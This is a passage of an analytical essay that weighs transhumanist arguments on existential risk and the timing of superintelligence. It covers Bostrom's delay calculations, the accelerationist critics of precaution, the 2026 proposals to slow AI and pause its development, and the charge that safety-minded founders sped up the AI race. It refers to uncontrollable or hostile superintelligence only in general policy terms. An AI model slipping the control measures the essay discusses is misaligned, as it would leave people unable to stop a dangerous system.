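| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
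| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes small. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it steadily but not quickly.

These waits are probably too short. Bostrom sets *m₀* at one in 40, so 2.5% of people die each year. That gives the right average lifespan, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population in a year. A constant death rate puts too many deaths in the early years, and in his formula the decision to stop waiting depends on the current death rate. If the rate is 1%, which allows for people now alive growing older, and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months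 to more than eight years when the risk starts at 20%, and from nine years to about 17 when it starts at 50%. The 97% threshold doesn't change.

Bostrom argues that people who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they are impatient for it to begin. He sums up his advice on when to pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": a pause of a few months or years is most useful between building the system and deploying it widely, because researchers should learn fastest once they have the finished system to study.

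The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off brings the best date forward. A breakthrough against ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would push it back. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, lowering the death rate before launch to its post-launch level extends the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. Transhumanists who work on ageing without superintelligence therefore make it easier to be careful with AI.

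In 2003, Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. His newer paper counts only the interests of people now alive. On that basis, if the chance of success is 80%, raising it by one point is worth a delay of less than two years. Bostrom hasn't withdrawn the earlier argument. He leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work, and says the newer paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

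A transhumanist who wants to prevent extinction only for the sake of people now alive cannot consistently demand safety regardless of the delay, because those people are dying while they wait.

### The case against precaution

Some transhumanists think their movement has become too cautious. In 2004 Max More set out the proactionary principle, which grew out of an online summit held by the Extropy Institute. He meant it as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it. More objected that people who follow this rule count the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. Under his principle, anyone who proposes a restriction must count the opportunities it would destroy, rely on science instead of popular fear, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger. The principle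 also gives great weight to people's freedom to innovate.

In his reply to Joy, More had already attacked relinquishment as unworkable and oppressive. The proactionary principle adds the moral objection that even an enforceable ban has victims, such as patients who die before someone develops a cure. More reports that even the transhumanists most worried about risk think trying to block progress would increase the danger. He warns that people who dwell on catastrophes may come to see them as inevitable, or even desirable.

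The principle is sound as a rule about what to count, and the delay calculation is consistent with it. The principle can therefore favour delay, since a severe restriction may be proportionate to a 20% risk of extinction. It is less convincing as a rule about who must prove their case, because if people may restrict a technology only once they have good evidence of harm, they may have to wait for a disaster to provide that evidence.

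The sociologist Steve Fuller goes further than More. In a 2015 essay on the IEET website, he calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treats risk as a threat to prevent instead of an opportunity. Fuller thinks a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and that severe disruption lets people pursue ideals that ordinary politics obstructs. His model is Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who made detailed plans for life after a nuclear war. Fuller credits such thinking with encouraging disability-friendly environments, and points out that the American military's wish to keep communications working under attack helped create the internet. He suggests imagining that some disasters have already happened and redesigning the world so people could carry on.

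Fuller's examples are endurable disasters, in the FAQ's sense, and people can take advantage of a disruption only if some of them survive it. The benefits he describes also came from preparing for a war that never took place. His practical advice is good, since stores of food and robust communications could keep a collapse from becoming permanent, but preventing a permanent collapse is part of the duty he criticises. A transhumanist who believes in wide access also cannot welcome a disaster that kills billions of people before they have access. Fuller admits that those who do not survive such a transition might not consider it a success.

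Fuller has a better point about cyborgs. Bostrom's scenario sets human beings against a separate machine, but Fuller expects the two to merge, so humanity might continue in a different body. This would make some kinds of replacement less alarming. However, merging would not protect people from a dangerous system that arrives first.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022, whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon and its other founders see economic and technological growth as part of a physical tendency for matter to organise itself in ways that use more energy. They claim no special loyalty to biological life. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, who has also adopted the label, argues that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that allowing such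 deaths is a form of murder.

Andreessen makes the wide-access argument but counts only the people who might die without AI, not those whom AI might kill. The argument from physics is weaker still, because a tendency in nature is not a reason to promote it. The unconscious machines in Bostrom's whimper scenario could use enormous amounts of energy with no one there to benefit. Accelerationists have a stronger case when they warn that anyone with the power to stop AI would also have great power over everyone who needs it.

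### What people can recover after a delay

The usual answer to all these critics is that people can make up for lost opportunities but cannot undo extinction. A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, and a civilisation that reaches the stars a century late loses very little of a long future. People who wait can still go ahead if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but nobody can undo the launch of a hostile superintelligence.

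This is true of humanity as a whole, but not of the 55 million people who die during each year of delay. The cure comes too late for them, and cryonics offers them a small chance at best. The answer therefore works only for someone who also cares about future generations or the continuation of humanity itself, because someone who cares only about the survival of people now alive has as much reason to prevent these deaths as deaths in a global catastrophe.

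Even so, being able to change plans has some value for people now alive. Bostrom models a series of safety tests that developers can use to decide when to launch. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly increase the risk, because developers can stop waiting when the results are good. He adds that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

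The answer also assumes that the delay will end. Bostrom counts permanent technological arrest as an existential disaster, so a pause that became a permanent ban could destroy the future it was supposed to protect. He lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, an exemption for national security might push the work into the military, or AI might advance explosively after the pause if computers and algorithms had kept improving during it. These risks are a reason to design a pause carefully and to decide in advance what would end it.

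### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. In the letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder points out that the signatories did not ask for a pause, only for the ability to brake if necessary, and that they disagreed about other matters.

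Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but cannot risk doing so alone. This is the free-rider problem the FAQ describes, here among a handful of firms. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to slow down together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

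Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He supports a delay even though he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with countries such as China. He prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developers could take it further only if they had evidence that it was safe. This rule would reduce the danger of a permanent ban, although a requirement that nobody could meet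 would have the same effect as a ban.

Amodei followed this with a second essay on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company also bars newly trained models that advance the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

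If Anthropic's delay postponed the benefits of AI by six weeks for everyone, it would lead to about 6.3 million deaths. On the earlier assumptions, the delay would have to raise the chance of success by about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. The real death toll is probably much lower because other companies are still working on AI, but their work also limits how much the delay can improve safety. Google, for example, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

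In his timing paper, Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. When a leading company gives up some of its lead, no new authority has to enforce the pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they have little lead to give up. His proposed waiting period fits Bostrom's advice better than postponing training does, because researchers would have the finished model to study. Bostrom's advice to move quickly until then assumes people will still be able to stop. If AI systems design their successors quickly enough, there may be little time between a system that is safe to study and one that nobody can control, so people would need a way to enforce the pause before they reached that point.

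The proposal has critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without saying how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that established companies will write the rules and keep newcomers out. Both worries are reasonable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that would restrain its rivals, since it had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. These are reasons for courts and legislators to supervise the regulator and for rules that new companies can meet, but they do not show that companies racing each other would choose a safe speed.

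From the other side, thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages the race by taking part in it, and that even the standards it wants others to copy are far too low. If so, a six-week delay by one competitor is a very small concession.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. For a transhumanist, a delay of a few weeks matters less than whether those limits could later be lifted. A temporary limit would give people time to learn whether they could trust the system, but a permanent one could rule out much of the posthuman future that many transhumanists want superintelligence to bring about.

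The case for any of these delays depends on what people do with the time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on safety and security, fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. Much of this makes it harder to steal and abuse a model. It is less clear how much it reduces the chance that developers give a superintelligence unintended aims, and nobody can reliably measure whether the delay has reduced the risk by even 0.06 percentage points.

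## The charge that the duty protects the transhumanist project

Some critics think that transhumanists who warn about existential risk mainly help to get dangerous technologies built. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, accuses them of "inoculation", which means admitting a project's faults in advance so that later criticism does it less harm. She is worried about these technologies too, but objects that transhumanists promote them while warning about them.

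### How warnings could help the project

Bostrom warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, so he is hard to dismiss as a naive optimist. But he has also said it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence, and he counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster. Gleiberman quotes him as saying that superintelligence will happen unless some cataclysm destroys us first. If people can't avoid building it and would be wrong to try, they can only discuss how to build it safely, and money and influence go to whoever promises to do so. Gleiberman compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when exaggerated American fears of Soviet missiles helped drive the arms race.

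Gleiberman finds evidence of a deliberate strategy in a 2002 document in which Hughes advised transhumanists that they would win more support if they worked to make new technologies safe and accepted a role for government. She thinks effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, later became a "Trojan horse" for the same programme. In her account, newcomers join to fund malaria nets and only later hear that the far future matters more.

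The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres blame a wider set of ideas. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, appeared in April 2024 in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace much of the motivation for AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and say that its developers use the language of safety "to evade accountability". *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates part of the charge, saying that fear of an apocalypse has not stopped these developers from building AGI but is their reason to build it first.

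Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the movement's philosophy implies that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control. This is wrong about Bostrom, who in 2003 was willing to accept millions of years of delay for a small gain in safety, and about Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop.

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, the media scholar Thomas (2024) argues that transhumanists treat technology as a neutral tool and pay too little attention to the capitalist economy in which companies develop it. He also argues that surveillance, pressure to conform and the treatment of people as instruments will undermine values transhumanists claim to hold, such as inclusivity, plurality and the continuous questioning of knowledge.

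Thomas's argument shows a gap in the FAQ. Bostrom groups the dangers into accidents and abuse, but a company might also do great harm by using a technology lawfully and as it intended. If the harm were permanent, it could be an existential disaster in Bostrom's own terms. Thomas gives transhumanists a reason to add such cases to their list, but not to ignore accidents and abuse.

### Whether the argument is unsound

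These critics make three claims that people often treat as one, though each needs different evidence: that the argument for the duty is unsound, that its advocates have mixed motives, and that acting on it has raised the risk.

To show that the argument is unsound, a critic has to undermine one of its premises, for example by showing that engineered organisms could not kill everyone or that no precaution would help. The history of transhumanism doesn't undermine any of them. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist, but that has no bearing on whether a mirror bacterium could spread. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think these ideological roots undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI risk. But the roots don't undermine the work's intellectual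 legitimacy, just as a drug company's wish to sell its drug doesn't prevent a good trial from showing that the drug works.

However, this reply is only fully convincing where outsiders can check the argument for themselves, as they can with Freitas's calculations about replicators. They can't check Bostrom's judgement that the risk is at least 20% in the same way, so they have to decide how far to trust him, and his hopes for the future are relevant to that. Readers therefore have good reason to look for estimates from people who don't share those hopes.

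Many people outside the transhumanist movement also worry about these risks. The biologists who warned about mirror life did not appeal to transhumanism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, came to fear extinction from AI after decades in the field. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says that neither belonged to the TESCREAL movements. Torres, a former longtermist, recalls how hard it was to get people like them to take superintelligence seriously.

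Gebru thinks Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and she compares the change to a religious conversion. That may explain how he came to take the argument seriously, but it doesn't show whether he was right to accept it. Researchers like Bengio show that people can accept the argument without wanting to become posthuman. They would be stronger evidence if they had reached the conclusion without first hearing it from the movement.

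Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, makes a similar point about people inside these movements. Effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share many assumptions about the future, yet Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might drive us extinct in thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. That is right if the probability of extinction is substantial, but if it is tiny, the case for making AI risk a priority depends much more on how much one values future lives.

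### Whether its advocates have mixed motives

Evidence of mixed motives would include private statements that contradict public ones, or warnings that start and stop as a person's interests change. The charge of inoculation, that transhumanists admit the dangers to protect their project, needs some test like this. Otherwise nothing could count against it, because critics could also call transhumanists reckless if they ignored the dangers. A fairer test is whether people who admit the danger give anything up because of it.

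Bostrom gave up little in the FAQ, where he rejected Joy's ban and continued to hope for superintelligence. But he stated those hopes openly, so the Trojan horse accusation fits him poorly. It fits better when an organisation recruits people to fight poverty and hopes to move them to another kind of work. Even then, Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders generally support both kinds.

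Yudkowsky's institute changed far more. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a self-improving AI. In 2002 it told donors that the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, was "the most effective means we know" of using money to do good. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its leaders now campaign for an international halt to frontier AI development, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gleiberman quotes Soares as saying in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. Soares and Yudkowsky may still hope for a posthuman future, but they are asking everyone, including their own supporters, to stop building the technology they once wanted most. They are also counterexamples to Thomas's suggestion that a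 transhumanist could hardly conclude that a technology's dangers outweigh its benefits.

Elon Musk's motives are harder to judge. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects the theory that his warnings are a tactic for winning the AI race, because he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics proposed that theory. The donation is evidence that he was worried, but he could sincerely fear the technology and still want to own it. Gebru argues that he predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development and started a rival company, xAI. Gebru says he announced xAI the next day. In fact he announced it in July, but he had registered it about two weeks before the letter came out, so he was already preparing to compete when the letter was published.

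The documents show that some motives were mixed. Hughes recommended attention to safety partly because it would be popular. But a popular policy can also be right, and people with mixed motives may still reduce the risk.

### What the institutes did

To show that acting on the duty has raised the risk, critics need evidence that people who feared dangerous technology caused it to arrive sooner or in less careful hands. They also need to show that any safety work those people did failed to offset the added risk.

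Nanotechnology offers little such evidence. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, and Treder was active in transhumanist organisations. In a 2003 paper they concluded that the safest course was a single programme to develop molecular manufacturing, followed by wide but restricted use. They offered the danger as a reason to build the technology, which is the pattern Gleiberman describes. But nobody set up the programme or built an assembler. Phoenix's main contribution was probably his work with Drexler, which showed that industry would not need free-living replicators and, if anything, reduced the danger.

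Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it in 2024. Its researchers studied existential risk and trained others to do so, but did not build advanced AI. The institute probably affected the AI race most through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. That December, he and Musk announced OpenAI.

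The Singularity Institute influenced the race more directly, although it never built the AI it had planned. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met the investor Peter Thiel through its annual conference, and his fund became an early backer. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was one of Altman's harshest critics, which may have influenced what Altman said, but Altman was in a good position to know why he had helped to found OpenAI.

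### How concern about AI figured in three companies

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was already close to this circle. He had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist, who popularised it in 2007, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Another founder, Demis Hassabis, came from neuroscience and game design and talked more about scientific discovery, so fear of AI was only one reason for starting the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly got Google to promise an ethics board.

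Concern about risk mattered more at OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was not a member of a transhumanist organisation, though he has since written favourably about people merging with machines. His reasoning was close to the argument Gleiberman attributes to Bostrom, and it turned the duty to reduce risk into a reason to compete.

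Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which secured it a seat on OpenAI's board and a chance to influence the company's approach to safety. Gleiberman thinks the grant had the opposite of its intended effect. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off an industry-wide race to build larger models. The dangers she lists, such as bias and disinformation, are not existential, but a faster race could make existential dangers worse. The influence that was supposed to justify the grant also turned out to be weak. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

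Anthropic is the clearest case of a company founded out of concern about risk. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, started it in 2021. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives money to existential risk research, and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic said it had trained a first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. It also argued that some safety research requires access to the most capable models. To get that access, Anthropic has to build such models itself, and it has become one of the leaders in the race to develop them.

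Gleiberman describes research on making AI safe and research on making it more capable as "a kind of good cop/bad cop routine", because both bring AGI closer. Her description fits at least one important method. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train AI systems using people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred, so that the systems could pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which also made it a much better product. However, this does not show that the research made people less safe, since a powerful system that ignored human preferences might be more dangerous.

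For a company, the question can be put as a sum. Suppose that a newcomer would be safer than its rivals by *g*, measured as the fall in the chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first. It has a chance *s* of being first, but its entry makes everyone hurry, which adds *d* to the risk whoever wins. Entering the race reduces the overall risk only if

*s* × *g* > *d*

Suppose the newcomer would reduce the risk by five percentage points if it won, and has a one in four chance of winning. Its entry then reduces the expected risk by 1.25 points. If the extra competition adds two points, the world is more dangerous, even though the founders were right that they would be more careful. This calculation leaves out the good a careful company can do without winning, such as developing safety methods that its rivals adopt or persuading governments to act. Amodei's call for a slower pace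 carries more weight because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down.

Nobody has measured *g* or *d*, so it is unknown whether the concern has raised the risk overall. The accusation is plausible for AI, because some of the people most worried about superintelligence funded or founded companies that are now racing to build it. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose founders cited the danger as a reason to compete and whose safeguards failed an early test. Whether the accusation holds for Anthropic depends on how much good the company does with its influence.

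### Whether others would have built it anyway

The usual defence is that these companies only joined a race that would have happened without them, and there is a good deal of truth in this. The researchers who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s hoped to simulate every aspect of intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term AGI became popular with researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of that goal by focusing on single tasks such as chess. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Commercial interest is also enough to explain much of the later enthusiasm. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes that OpenAI made the term AGI central to its marketing.

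This makes it unlikely that TESCREAL beliefs were necessary for the race, though they may have made it start earlier. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) quotes a more careful statement by Gebru and Torres, that these ideologies drive the race even though not everyone building AGI subscribes to them. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people with these beliefs provided early money and ambition for a project that scientists and large companies also had reasons to pursue.

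But even if someone else would eventually have built the technology, the timing matters. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's policy of differential technological development has to admit that worried investors and founders may have brought AGI forward by several years that could have been spent on safety research. The defence also does little to excuse the founders, because people who create a hazard are responsible for it even if a competitor was ready to do the same.

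*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) adds that talk of AGI as the next stage of history hides choices that particular companies and investors made, and that hiding them makes opposition look unreasonable. Predicting AGI can also help to bring it about. Altman expected someone else to build AGI, so he helped to start a company, which gave other developers one more competitor to worry about.

Biologists have shown that people can respond differently. In 2024, those who had hoped to create mirror bacteria asked everyone to stop, when they could have argued that somebody would do it eventually, so careful scientists should do it first. However, they had far less to lose than an AI company does.
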